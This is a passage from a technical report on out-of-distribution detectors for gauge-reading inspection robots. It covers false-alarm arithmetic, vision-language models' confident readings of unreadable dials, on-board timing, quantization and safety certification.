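Ho and colleagues do not consider their OOD videos dangerous, because the robot reports no measurement in them. The known failures are dangerous because the robot reports a wrong measurement. The detector's success on OOD videos is therefore success on harmless cases, although it would seem to be what the study offers a plant worried about the unexpected. To detect the dangerous failures, the researchers trained a model on examples they had in advance.

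This criticism is fair, but it understates the result. The rule labels a video as a known failure only if the success model flags it, and the success model was trained without any failures. It must therefore have flagged at least 34 of the 37 known failures, along with 50 of the 53 OOD videos, while raising at most four false alarms on 45 successes. A site that only needs to know whether to trust a view could do without the failure model. The failure model identifies the type of problem, which helps the robot choose between zooming in and coming back later.

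Whether glare is harmless also depends on the gauge reader. If the reader were a network that always outputs a number, the 53 out-of-distribution videos would belong to the dangerous class, and flagging 50 of them would be valuable.

The serious gap in the study is that it has no evidence on whether the detector catches misreadings of sharp, centred, well-lit pictures, such as one of the replacement gauge with a 0–16 bar scale. All the failures in the study are bad views, such as a dial behind a pipe. One of its side results suggests that the detector would miss misreadings of clear pictures.

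Ho and colleagues repeated the test with frames reduced from 1,200 × 700 pixels to 256 × 144, half the width used in the main test. The detector did slightly better, correctly labelling 50 of the 53 OOD videos and as many failures and successes as before. At that size, a dial 200 pixels wide shrinks to 43 pixels, and a 4-pixel needle to less than one. A detector that works this well without a clear view of the needle is probably responding to glare, blur and framing, so it can't be expected to detect that the reader output 6 bar when the needle was at 8.

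So the study supports using a detector only to check whether the robot has a good view of the gauge. This check is useful because bad views are common. To catch misreadings of good views, engineers still need the other measures, such as testing each part of the scale and comparing dial readings with those from pressure transmitters.

### Twelve flags, one of them real

Suppose a vendor ran a detector of this quality on 120,000 inspections a month, the volume ANYbotics reports, and 1% of the inputs were truly abnormal. With 90% detection and 10% false alarms, the numbers would be as follows:

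| | Abnormal inputs | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,200 | 118,800 |
| Flagged | 1,080 | 11,880 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 106,920 |

Only 1,080 of the 12,960 flags, or one in twelve, would mark abnormal inputs. The detector would still reduce the share of abnormal inputs among those it accepts from 1% to 0.11%. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the flagged inputs would take 108 hours a month, compared with 1,000 hours for reviewing every input.

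The false alarm rate is uncertain. If all four mislabelled successes in the study were false alarms, the confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2.5% to 21%, or 3,000 to 25,000 false alarms a month.

On a daily round of 120 points, staff would see about twelve false alarms and one real alarm. If they eventually opened only half of the flagged photographs, the 1,080 catches would fall to 540. A worse detector that caught 60% of abnormal inputs and raised false alarms on 1% of normal ones would give 720 catches and 1,188 false alarms, so more than a third of its flags would be real. If that higher share kept staff opening every flagged photograph, they would find more problems with the worse detector, 720 instead of 540.

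The robot can do some of the sorting itself by taking a second photograph before it calls anyone. Suppose this step clears nine in ten of the false alarms but also wrongly clears one in ten of the real ones. People would then receive 1,188 false alarms and 972 real ones, so nearly half would be real, but the misses would rise from 120 to 228. Whether the second photograph is worthwhile depends on what the missed inputs show, because missing one more photograph of a leak is worse than missing twenty more of a greasy dial.

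The ratio of real to false flags gets worse as abnormal inputs become rarer. If they made up 0.1% of the total, the same detector would give 108 real flags and 11,988 false ones, so only one flag in 112 would be real. This effect does not appear in Ho and colleagues' test set because two-thirds of its videos were bad.

### An unusual photograph or an unusual plant

The arithmetic puts all abnormal photographs in one category, but a photograph can be abnormal because of the camera's view or because something is wrong with the plant. These cases need different responses, and an OOD score does not distinguish between them.

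| | Plant normal | Plant abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph | Clean dial at 6 bar: accept the reading | Clean dial at 8 bar, well covered in training: report it and raise a work order |
| Unfamiliar photograph | Low sun on the glass: take another photograph | Steam from a leaking flange in front of the dial: call a person |

The detector should pass a clear photograph of a gauge showing a dangerous pressure, because the gauge reader is meant to report that pressure. But the detector is likely to flag the photograph if the site's archive has no photographs of high pressures. If the software withholds every flagged reading, the operator will not see the one the site most needs. Engineers can avoid this by showing the operator the flagged value, marked as unreliable, along with the photograph.

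Retaking a photograph of a pressure gauge can hide a leak even when the second reading is correct. If a gasket leaks in bursts and the robot waits for a clear view, it records a normal 6 bar, and only the rejected photograph shows the vapour. A person or a second program has to check the rejected photographs for signs of a leak.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a more active response, in which a robot that finds a gauge out of range looks again from another angle, checks the related valve and files a report with its evidence. The same routine would suit an OOD flag. It would replace "unfamiliar" with a specific description, such as "vapour near flange 12, gauge reads 6 bar", before the control room had to respond. The extra checks also give the software more chances to wrongly dismiss a real leak, so the report should include the first photograph.

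### Detecting trouble from the robot's motion

*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) reports even higher figures for ODiSAR, a detector that works on a robot's motion instead of its pictures. A network forecasts the robot's next movements and then tries to reconstruct its own forecast. A large reconstruction error counts as out of distribution (OOD). The network also makes the forecast several times with some of its units randomly switched off, and the variation between the forecasts indicates how uncertain the network is.

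Isaku and colleagues tested the detector in simulation on a car ferry and an indoor wheeled robot. The ferry ran 20-minute manoeuvres, with extra wind, waves and current between minutes 7 and 14. For the robot, they added random noise to its estimate of its own position and speed for 80 seconds. These disturbances were the out-of-distribution (OOD) cases.

AUROC measures how well a detector's score ranks out-of-distribution cases above familiar ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. ODiSAR reached 97.5% on the ferry and 96.5% on the indoor robot. A simpler detector that used only the forecasting error came close, with 95.4% on the ferry and 96.6% on the indoor robot.

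The two detectors differed much more once the researchers fixed a threshold. On the ferry, ODiSAR had an F1 score of 94% and the simpler detector had 64%. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of OOD cases caught. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but not that engineers have found it. A buyer should ask a vendor for false alarms and missed detections at the threshold the robot will use.

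Even the 94% would not hold at a plant. The disturbance lasted seven of the test's 20 minutes, so about a third of the data was OOD. At the setting that detected 95% of OOD cases, ODiSAR also raised false alarms on about 5% of familiar ones. If only 1% of cases at the plant were abnormal, about one alarm in six would be real.

The uncertainty estimate was less reliable than the flags. On the ferry, the network's uncertainty was high for most of the cases it flagged, which is reasonable. On the indoor robot, its uncertainty was low for every case, familiar or not, although it made more mistakes there. Isaku and colleagues suggest that a narrow training set may have made the network overconfident.

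ODiSAR cannot detect a wrong gauge reading because it does not use images. It could complement a camera check by detecting wheel slip or a failing position sensor. The ODiSAR paper also reports an attempt to collect OOD data on a real robot, in which introducing faults proved difficult and possibly unsafe. It suggests using sandy or oily floors and glass obstacles instead. In a gas plant, an oily floor would itself be an inspection finding, so the distinction between an unusual input and an unusual condition in the plant also applies to motion data.

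### General models that read gauges

OOD detection makes most sense for a small network trained on one site's photographs, which can easily lack examples of a repainted gauge or a foggy morning. Large multimodal models, which can answer questions about a picture, are trained on enormous collections of text and images that probably include many such examples. If few site images differ from that training data, a separate OOD check may add little.

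Inspection robots already use these models. Boston Dynamics moved customers of its AIVI-Learning inspection service to Google's Gemini models on 8 April 2026 and added gauge reading. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that customers have more than 1,500 Spot robots. Not all of these robots use the service.

Google's models have quickly become more accurate at reading instruments. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports success rates on an instrument-reading test of 23% for the previous robotics model, 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 86% for the new model. The new model reaches 93% when it can also zoom in, mark points on the dial and run code to calculate the proportions. In July, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a successor that reads more kinds of instrument, including rulers and liquid thermometers, and does better than the earlier model.

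Independent tests give much lower figures. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (October 2025), from the FlagEval team at the research institute BAAI, found that the best of 18 models read 30.2% of real instruments correctly, even though the team had removed blurry and partly hidden images. That test is old by the field's standards, but *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) more recently tested 24 models on 2,922 tasks from real industrial monitoring and found that the best got both value and unit right in only 25.7% of them. That figure comes from the best of five runs, so a typical run would be worse.

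The gap between 93% and 25.7% has several likely causes. Shen and colleagues used cluttered scenes, often with several instruments, and many of their gauges came from electrical equipment. They tested general-purpose models, while Google's robotics model can zoom and calculate. Google also chose its own test images and does not say how close a reading had to be to count as correct. Neither figure can be applied to a gas plant's pressure dials, so a site would have to test the model on its own gauges. In *Orbit AI learning*, a Google Cloud listing for a conference talk, Boston Dynamics says that models "require domain-specific adaptation to perform reliably" in specialised environments.

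Even a 93% success rate would leave about eight wrong readings in a round of 120 dials. The FlagEval team found that models often confuse neighbouring marks on the scale, so some of these errors would be harmless, such as reading 6.1 bar instead of 6.0. Success rates do not separate these small errors from larger ones like reading 6 bar when the dial shows 8.

*Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of models' reading errors on 54 videos of moving gauges. To pass, a model's readings had to have an average error of at most 5% of the gauge's range (0.5 bar on a 10 bar dial) and follow the gauge's movement closely. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed in two settings with a linear depth gauge but failed in all the others, as did GPT-5.3 Instant and two Gemini 3 models. Some models reported a constant value while the needle moved. Missing the movement is a minor problem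 for most dials, because a slowly rising pressure looks still during a single visit. It matters more beside a pump, where a swinging needle may be the first sign of a fault.

Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, and accuracy will probably keep improving. The case for a separate check therefore depends less on how often these models are wrong than on whether they still output an answer when the image does not show enough to support one.

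### Do they decline when they cannot see?

Shen and colleagues included tasks that no one could answer because the needle was hidden, the scale was out of view or the target gauge was missing. Models often gave a confident value and unit anyway. On oil-level gauges, many outputs contained words from elsewhere in the picture, such as "STOP". The best model scored 51.8% on a measure of whether its confidence matched its correctness. Of the wrong values, 37% had mixed causes, 21% were due to the camera angle and 18% to partial obstruction. A simple check of the view could catch many of these errors.

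*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on poor visibility. They added simulated fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and asked five small open vision-language models to identify an object from four options. Accuracy fell about halfway to chance when visibility dropped to 12–16 metres. At 2 metres the models were guessing, yet four of the five still gave their answers an average probability of 68% to 84%. The fifth was underconfident even on clear images.

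The models did much better when the researchers added an option to say that the image was too unclear to decide. They then declined to answer at about the point where their accuracy fell. The wording mattered, since one model declined too late when the option was just "I don't know". Engineers at a plant can make a similar change without retraining anything, by adding "too much steam to read" or "needle hidden" to the permitted answers.

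Fauzan and Surya also found that the five severity levels in a standard set of fog tests correspond to visibility of 55 to 110 metres, which is too clear to cause many errors. Passing all five levels therefore would not show a vendor how its model performs in a cloud of steam. But the experiment used models with only 2 to 5 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Other recent tests on different tasks had similar results. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in seven steps and found that models often kept the same answer throughout, even when no outlines remained. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions with hidden objects or misleading angles. No model both recognised more than 55% of the problem cases and was right in more than 55% of its refusals.

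In an example from Graesser and Xu, the older Gemini robotics model marked a wheelbarrow that was not in the picture, and the newer one correctly marked nothing. One example is weak evidence of progress, but a gauge reader needs this ability to recognize when something is absent. Boston Dynamics also lets customers see the reasoning behind each answer. That can help a person who has already opened the photograph, though a wrong reading may come with a plausible explanation.

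Engineers should not rely on a vision-language model's own forecast of how well it will cope with bad images. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared models' forecasts of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy as image quality fell. For nearly every model, the average accuracy drop of the other models predicted its drop better than its own forecast did. Proprietary models forecast better than open ones, but no better than that average.

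This result also weakens another check, having two different models read the same dial and comparing their answers. If the same conditions reduce the accuracy of most models, both may fail together. The comparison would still catch the errors if the two wrong readings differed, but a site would need to test whether they do under its own steam and glare.

A broadly trained model therefore still needs a separate check, but broad training changes which checks are possible. Checks that measure distances between features need the network's internal values, which a customer of a cloud service usually does not get. The customer also cannot compare a photograph with the training data, because the vendor keeps that data private. The customer can still assess the photograph before the model processes it, using an image-quality check or a small detector calibrated on the site's own good views. This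 approach suits the strength that Ho and colleagues' detector showed.

An independent check is also useful with a cloud service because the model may change after the site has tested it. Boston Dynamics updates its models continuously, without any action by the customer. Testing each update on a fixed set of the site's own photographs, including some that nobody can read, would show whether the model still reads the legible ones and declines to read the rest.

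## Whether a detector can run in time on the robot's own computer

A small detector that screens photographs before a cloud model reads them would most naturally run on the robot's own computer, which already handles walking, mapping and obstacle avoidance. Whether the detector can still finish in time depends on what the robot does with the result. A flag on the camera's view of a walkway has to arrive within a fraction of a second, while a flag on a gauge photograph can usually wait for minutes.

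### Why robots do much of their own computing

Running the detector on the robot's own computer avoids relying on a remote connection. Steel vessels and pipe racks block radio signals, so a robot may lose its connection behind a compressor. Even a good link adds delay, which matters when something is in the robot's path. Many offshore platforms also forbid outside connections for security reasons.

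Ho and colleagues ran their gauge detector on an outside computer because restrictions on their shared Spot robot prevented them from installing it on board. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of network delay. At that rate, a robot inspecting 120 points would spend six hours waiting. The images are too small to explain the delay, since two uncompressed frames of 1,200 × 700 pixels come to about 5 MB, which a link of 20 megabits per second could carry in two seconds. The delay probably came from their particular connection or software, and improving these might remove most of it. Ho and colleagues suspect that the detector would fit on the robot, since its files take up at most 1.5 GB, but they did not try it.

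### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot moves at speed v when a hazard comes into view, and its detector takes a time t to raise a flag. The robot covers v·t before it begins to brake. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a time v/a to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The table assumes braking at 2 m/s². The delays of 0.054 and 0.8 seconds come from experiments described below, and 0.45 m/s is the speed of Taurob's inspection robot.

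| Speed | Distance with a 0.054 s delay | Distance with a 0.8 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m/s | 0.07 m | 0.41 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 1.05 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.11 m | 2.60 m |

Engineers can also start from the distance D at which the camera first shows the hazard and work out the longest delay they can accept:

t = D/v − v/(2a)

If a robot can see only one metre past a corner, the detector has 2.1 seconds at 0.45 m/s and 0.75 seconds at 1 m/s. At 2 m/s it has no time, because the robot needs the whole metre to brake. On wet grating, a robot might brake at only 1 m/s², which adds 0.25 m to its braking distance at 1 m/s.

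The delay t is longer than the detector's running time because it also includes the wait for the next camera frame and the time to pass on the stop command. If a hazard appears just after the detector starts on a frame, the detector has to finish that frame and then process a new one, so a detector that takes 0.4 seconds per image can take up to 0.8 seconds to detect the hazard.

A certified laser scanner can stop the robot for a solid obstacle even if the detector is late. The detector's time limit is stricter for hazards that a scanner may miss, such as a lifted floor panel, if the site relies on the camera to detect them.

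A gauge reading has a much looser deadline. In practice, the check has to finish before the robot leaves the gauge, because the robot can retake a bad photograph only while it is there. A three-second check adds six minutes to a round of 120 points, and a 30-second check adds an hour.

### Flags that came too late

*Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that shows what happens when a detector misses its deadline. The researchers used a Duckiebot, a small wheeled teaching robot, with a Raspberry Pi 3B+ as its computer. They ran the detector on this inexpensive board's four-core processor, without a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs neural networks.

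The robot followed a lane towards an obstacle 70 cm away. A variational autoencoder scored the newest camera image each time, skipping any older ones that had arrived while it was processing the previous image. If the score exceeded the threshold, the robot stopped its wheels. The researchers repeated this 40 times with four kinds of obstacle.

The robot hit the obstacle in five runs. In all five, at least one image taken before the collision scored above the threshold, but the score came too late. The detector's median running time was about 0.54 seconds, but its last two executions before each collision took from 0.62 to 1.33 seconds. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that a cause was the operating system, an ordinary version of Linux that does not guarantee when a program gets processor time.

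A vendor that quotes only the average running time therefore leaves out the slowest time, which matters most. At 1 m/s, a robot travels 0.79 m farther in 1.33 seconds than in 0.54 seconds. A buyer should ask for the slowest times measured over a long test with all the robot's other software running.

At this threshold, the detector would also flag one in five familiar images. If successive scores were independent, a detector that ran every 0.54 seconds would stop the robot on a clear road about every three seconds. With about seven detector runs per trip, it would also raise at least one false alarm in about 79% of trips on a clear road. A flag in every trip is therefore weaker evidence of good detection than it sounds. Yuhas and colleagues note that a lower threshold would prevent some collisions but cause more unnecessary stops.

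### Sharing a processor and memory

In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) then tried a faster computer, a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory, which is one of NVIDIA's small computers for robots and similar machines. They also patched Linux to make its timing more predictable.

The robot followed its lane with conventional image processing, looked for rubber ducks and other objects with a neural network, and ran an OOD detector that watched for unusual motion. Confetti simulated falling snow. The chosen detector averaged 53 ms per run on its own. When all three tasks ran together, its response time stayed below 800 ms. That was fast enough to stop this slow robot, but the 800 ms limit is about 15 times the detector's average when it ran alone.

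Object detection slowed down more, taking 163 ms by itself and far longer alongside the other tasks. Yuhas and Easwaran believe the processor was almost fully loaded and the memory was full, so the computer had to keep moving data in and out of storage. In this demonstration, the object detector's output was only shown on a display. On an inspection robot, a familiarity check could slow the network that looks for people in the same way.

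A faster detector can also give better results. Yuhas and Easwaran compared four versions, and the one that took 53 ms had an F1 score of 0.97, while one that took 70 ms scored 0.90. Their search for a good image size took computing time before deployment but added none on the robot.

Memory can run out while the processor still has spare capacity. Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, ran three object detectors, one at a time, on a Jetson Nano with 4 GB. Peak memory use averaged 2.6 to 2.8 GB, while the GPU was only 23–24% busy. Adding Ho and colleagues' detector would exceed the 4 GB if its files took as much room in memory as in storage. The newer Jetson Orin Nano has 8 GB, but its main processor and GPU share that memory, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026).

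Pasandideh and colleagues also found that poor-quality images did not slow the detectors much. In runs of up to 212,205 images with artificial fog, ice, blur and other faults, the detectors processed 99% of images within about 31 ms. This is encouraging because a robot in fog still needs detections on time. In the Duckiebot experiments, competition between programs seems to have been a bigger problem than difficult images.

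Moving the check to separate hardware avoids some of this competition. The Jetson Orin NX has a GPU and two smaller neural network accelerators that often go unused. Raju (2026), in *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines*, measured the effect of running a second network alongside an object detector on this board.

| Arrangement | Frames per second | Time per frame |
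|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 13.3 | 75 ms |
| One classifier added on the same GPU | 10.5 | 95 ms |
| Two classifiers added on the same GPU | 9.6 | 104 ms |
| One or two classifiers on the separate accelerators | 12.5 | 80 ms |

The added networks classified people's attributes, so this was not a test of OOD detection, but a detector of similar size might need almost as little computing power. Using the accelerators delays the classifier's result by one frame, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 8 cm. The accelerators also don't support several common types of layer, so Raju had to replace parts of the network and write a script to convert it.

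### Battery and heat

Energy is a minor constraint when analysing gauge photographs. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the power that a Jetson Orin Nano used to estimate the length of greenhouse cucumbers, which, like reading a gauge, involves finding an object in an image and measuring it. Each cucumber took 42 joules. At that rate, 120 gauges would use 1.4 watt-hours. Checking the path continuously uses more energy, because a computer that draws 10 watts throughout a two-hour round uses 20 watt-hours.

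A lower power mode may not save energy. The board drew 29% less power in its 7-watt mode than in its 15-watt mode but took 2.4 times as long, so it used 73% more energy per cucumber. Most of the extra energy was what the board would have used while idle. Excluding idle energy, the 7-watt mode used 16% more. For a robot whose computer stays on anyway, the longer delay is a stronger reason than energy use to avoid the low-power mode.

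Heat is harder to manage in an explosion-protected robot because its computer sits in a sealed chamber. Processors slow down to avoid overheating, so a detector that usually meets its deadline could miss it on a hot day. Kaur and colleagues ran a Raspberry Pi 4 without a fan for 30 minutes in a laboratory at 21 °C. It peaked at 53 °C, 32 degrees above the room temperature and well below the 80 °C at which it slows down. ANYmal X is rated for surroundings of up to 50 °C. At that temperature, the same 32-degree rise would take the board to 82 °C, even without a sealed chamber.

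A timing test on an open bench is not enough to show that a detector will run in time inside the robot. Engineers should repeat the test in the closed housing, at the highest permitted temperature, for as long as a full inspection round. The detector won't necessarily overheat there, because a robot maker can conduct heat from the processor to the outer casing.

### What each kind of detector costs

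The OOD methods described earlier differ greatly in how much computation they add. The figures in the table are for a network that summarises each image as 1,000 features and stores each number in four bytes.

| Method | Extra network runs per image | Extra memory | Use of a separate accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality check | None | Almost none | Not needed |
| Softmax or energy score | None | Almost none | Not needed, since the main network supplies the logits |
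| Mahalanobis distance | None | About 4 MB for the covariance matrix | Works if the converted network still outputs its features |
| Nearest neighbours | None | 200 MB for 50,000 training images | The search probably has to run on the main processor or GPU |
| Latent divergence | One encoder | The encoder | Works if the accelerator supports every layer |
| Reconstruction error | One encoder and one decoder | Both networks | Works if the accelerator supports every layer |
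| Ensemble of five | Four more full networks | Four more full networks | Possible, but the networks may have to take turns |
| World model | One encoder and one forecasting network | About 1.4 GB of files in the gauge study | Doubtful at this size |

Methods that reuse the main network's results need by far the least computation. For 1,000 features, the Mahalanobis distance needs about a million multiplications, plus a small number for each class, and a nearest-neighbour search through 50,000 images needs about 50 million. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reports that the main part of a vision network performs billions per image. With an archive of 5,000 gauge photographs, the nearest-neighbour store would shrink to 20 MB.

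Reusing the main network's features saves computation but makes the detector dependent on that network. The detector misses whatever those features leave out, and it stops if the network crashes. An autoencoder avoids this dependence but needs computing resources of its own.

Ensembles are hard to fit into a short time budget. Five networks that each took 163 ms, like Yuhas and Easwaran's object detector, would need about 0.8 seconds if they ran one after another. This is too slow for a robot rounding a blind corner at 1 m/s, but it adds less than two minutes to a round of 120 gauges. The choice of detector should therefore depend on whether it checks the robot's path or its gauge readings.

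### Training a smaller detector

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, applied it to a detector that reports whether rain or the background makes an image unfamiliar. Knowing the cause helps a robot choose a response. It might wait for rain to pass but call a person about a strange background.

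The researchers halved the number of units in each layer and trained the smaller network to produce the same codes as the original. Extra training conditions kept information about rain and background in separate parts of the code. They ran both versions on the CPU of a Jetson Nano because another network might need the GPU.

| | Original | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12.4 MB | 4.37 MB |
| Average running time | 132 ms | 54 ms |
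| AUROC for rain | 97% | about 86% |
| AUROC for background | 88% | about 80% |

Rahiminasab and colleagues describe the performance as preserved, which seems too generous. The share of pairs in which a familiar image scored higher than an unfamiliar one rose from 3% to about 14% for rain and from 12% to about 20% for background.

The smaller, distilled network saves 78 ms per check, or about 8 cm of travel at 1 m/s. The shorter stopping distance alone does not justify so many more ranking errors. The distilled network is more useful when the processor must also run other software. At five checks a second, the original network would occupy the processor about 66% of the time, and the distilled one about 27%.

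The test images came from a driving simulator, so the losses could be different in a plant. The 54 ms covers only the network's running time and is not comparable with the 800 ms response time in the 2022 demonstration, where three programs shared the computer.

### Lower precision moves the scores

Quantization saves time and memory by storing a network's numbers less precisely. A converter picks a step size s and replaces each number x with round(x/s), the nearest whole number of steps. With 8 bits, the range from −8 to 8 is divided into 255 steps of about 0.06. With 4 bits, it is divided into only 15 steps of about 1.07, so two values that differ by 1 may round to the same number.

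These rounding errors pass through every layer and can change the OOD score. Suppose quantization multiplies every score by 0.8. In the earlier calibration example, engineers set the threshold at 4.1, the 19th of 20 scores. An unfamiliar photograph that used to score 5.0 now scores 4.0 and passes. If the engineers run the same 20 photographs through the quantized model and set the threshold at the new 19th score, 3.28, the robot flags the unfamiliar photograph again. Recalibrating takes seconds or minutes and requires no new photographs, so there is little reason to keep the old threshold.

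In Raju's experiment on a real network, one form of 8-bit conversion lowered accuracy only from 94.5% to 94.0%, but it shifted the outputs enough to push borderline cases across a fixed threshold. The converter's default method for choosing step sizes lowered accuracy to 75%. Training the network with simulated rounding brought accuracy to 95%.

Quantizing a model can change its confidence while barely changing its accuracy on familiar images. In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) quantized four vision transformers, a common modern type of image model. At 8 bits, the most accurate model lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but its negative log-likelihood, which penalises confidence in wrong answers, rose from 0.733 to 0.819. A confidence threshold set before quantization could therefore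 be out of date, and the usual accuracy test might not reveal the problem.

Resetting the threshold cannot repair a detector that can no longer rank images by how unfamiliar they are. Kuang and Wong tested the softmax score using AUPR, which reflects both the share of flags that are correct and the share of unfamiliar images that are flagged. At 4 bits, AUPR fell by an average of 9.5 to 19.2 percentage points, depending on the model, with the largest drops in the two models pretrained on a larger dataset. It fell much less at 8 and 6 bits, so 8-bit conversion is a reasonable starting point and 4-bit conversion needs a strong reason.

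Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found a similar problem with recognition. When they reduced a small vision transformer to 4-bit precision, its accuracy fell by 0.9 points on clean images and by 5.6 points, from 39.5% to 33.8%, on images with badly altered contrast. Fog and glare also alter contrast, so a gauge-reading model could pass its test on clear photographs even if the reduced precision had made it worse in bad conditions. A small correction network recovered 2.7 of the lost 5.6 points with almost no extra computation.

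In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) ran more than 700,000 evaluations on models that match images with text and found that quantization sometimes improved OOD detection. They think the rounding removes fine detail and makes the models rely on broader, more stable features. That could be a disadvantage for a gauge reader, which depends on seeing a thin needle. They also found that quantizing a model after training generally makes its confidence scale obsolete, so even an improved detector needs a new threshold.

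A site also cannot rely on another model's results to predict how well its own detector will perform after quantization. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) describes two models that had the same design and similar scores at full precision, but whose scores differed by up to 25% after quantization.

Conversion can also break a model without slowing it down. Kaur and colleagues' fully 8-bit cucumber detector was the fastest version they ran on the Raspberry Pi, at 793 ms instead of 1,929 ms, but it found no cucumbers. One output block held both positions from 0 to 640 and confidences from 0 to 1, and the converter used the same step size, 7.71, for both. A confidence of 0.85 was about a ninth of a step, so it rounded to zero. Keeping the last part of the network at full precision fixed this but raised the running time to 1,406 ms.

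If an OOD detector failed this way and all its scores became zero, it would never raise a flag, and the robot would appear to be working normally. After every conversion, engineers should test the deployed version on both familiar photographs and ones it should flag.

The time saved may also be small. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports that reducing precision from 16 to 8 bits on a Jetson AGX Orin cut the delay by about 13%. With the same reduction, a 100 ms check would take 87 ms, and a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 1.3 cm less during the check. If the robot already meets its time budget at 16 bits, engineers can reasonably keep 16-bit precision.

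### Fitting the check to the task

Slowing the robot is the simplest remedy. Going from 1 m/s to 0.45 m/s near a blind corner increases the time available to the detector from 0.75 to 2.1 seconds. Driving a whole one-kilometre route at the lower speed would add about 20 minutes, so it makes more sense to slow down only where the robot cannot see far ahead.

Checking fewer frames also saves computing time. If a camera records 30 frames a second and the detector checks every tenth, up to a third of a second may pass before the detector processes a frame showing a new hazard. At 1 m/s, the robot travels up to 0.33 m in that time. For gauges, the robot needs to check only the photographs it will read, about 120 per round.

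Some systems switch to a smaller model when the computer gets busy. *RAMS* (2026) tested this on a Jetson Orin. A medium-sized model took about 10 ms when the computer was idle, and under heavy load the system switched to a much smaller one that took about 4 ms. This keeps the delay short, but smaller models are usually less accurate, and the heaviest load may come in a cluttered area where accuracy matters most. Each model also needs its own OOD threshold.

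None of these measures guarantees that a score will arrive on time, so the robot also needs a rule for late scores. With a simple timer, the robot can treat a missing score as a flag and slow down until the score arrives. Engineers can test the timer without knowing anything about the network. It might have prevented the five Duckiebot collisions, but a limit of 0.54 seconds, the median running time, would have triggered on about half of all checks. The limit has to be long enough for normal runs, and the robot has to move slowly enough to stop within it.

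For readings, a site can combine a quick check on the robot with a slower one elsewhere. The robot might use an image-quality check to decide at once whether to retake a photograph, then send doubtful ones to a larger model on the site's server. If it sent 12 of 120 photographs and each took three minutes, the server would finish in 36 minutes. However, bad photographs that passed the quick check would not reach the server. If the quick check caught 90% of bad photographs and the server confirmed 90% of those, together they would catch only 81%.

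Sending every photograph avoids that loss. At three minutes each, the server would need six hours to process 120 photographs, and it could do this after the robot has returned to its charging station. That is soon enough for a slow pressure rise, but not for a leak.

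## What can be certified today, and under which law

A detector that runs fast enough still needs some form of approval before a site can rely on it for safety. As of early December 2026, an inspection robot can get certificates for its explosion protection and for individual safety parts, such as a laser scanner or a stop controller. These certificates don't cover how well the robot's neural networks interpret images. From 20 January 2027, EU law will require an outside assessment of some learned components, but there is no agreed method for doing this.

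### What each approval examines

| Approval | What it examines | Does it examine learned perception? |
|---|---|---|
| ATEX, IECEx or UL 6260 certificate | Mainly whether the robot could ignite gas | No |
| SIL rating of a scanner or safety controller | The reliability of one detection or stop function | No |
| CE marking under the current Machinery Directive | The machine's hazards, usually in the maker's own assessment | Only if the maker relies on it for safety |
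| Third-party assessment under the Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Listed high-risk components and machines | Yes, if the network performs a safety function and falls in a listed category |
| A classification society's guidelines for machine learning | The learned system itself | Yes, but the guidelines are not a legal approval |

For most machines, the CE marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets EU requirements, not a certificate. If a certified scanner stops the robot, the manufacturer need not count the navigation network as a safety function in the risk assessment or show how often it fails to detect a person.

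### Where IEC 61508 does not fit a neural network

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before deep networks became the main method of image recognition. It does not ban them, but four of its basic requirements assume software that people wrote line by line.

The first is the specification. Clause 7.2 of Part 3, which covers software, requires engineers to specify what the software must do for safety. They can write "stop when a person is within two metres", but they cannot define "person" as conditions on pixels that cover a worker crouching behind a flange or half hidden by steam. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, call this the semantic gap.

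Code coverage has the opposite problem, because it is too easy to achieve. The standard recommends tests that execute every statement in the code and, at higher SILs, every branch. A typical image network runs the same multiplications and additions on every photograph, so a single photograph executes practically every statement. The main branch occurs in each unit, which either passes a number on or replaces it with zero, and one photograph will almost certainly trigger both outcomes somewhere in the network. An untrained network with random numbers would pass the same test. Engineers could instead try to test every combination of active and inactive units, but 1,000 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

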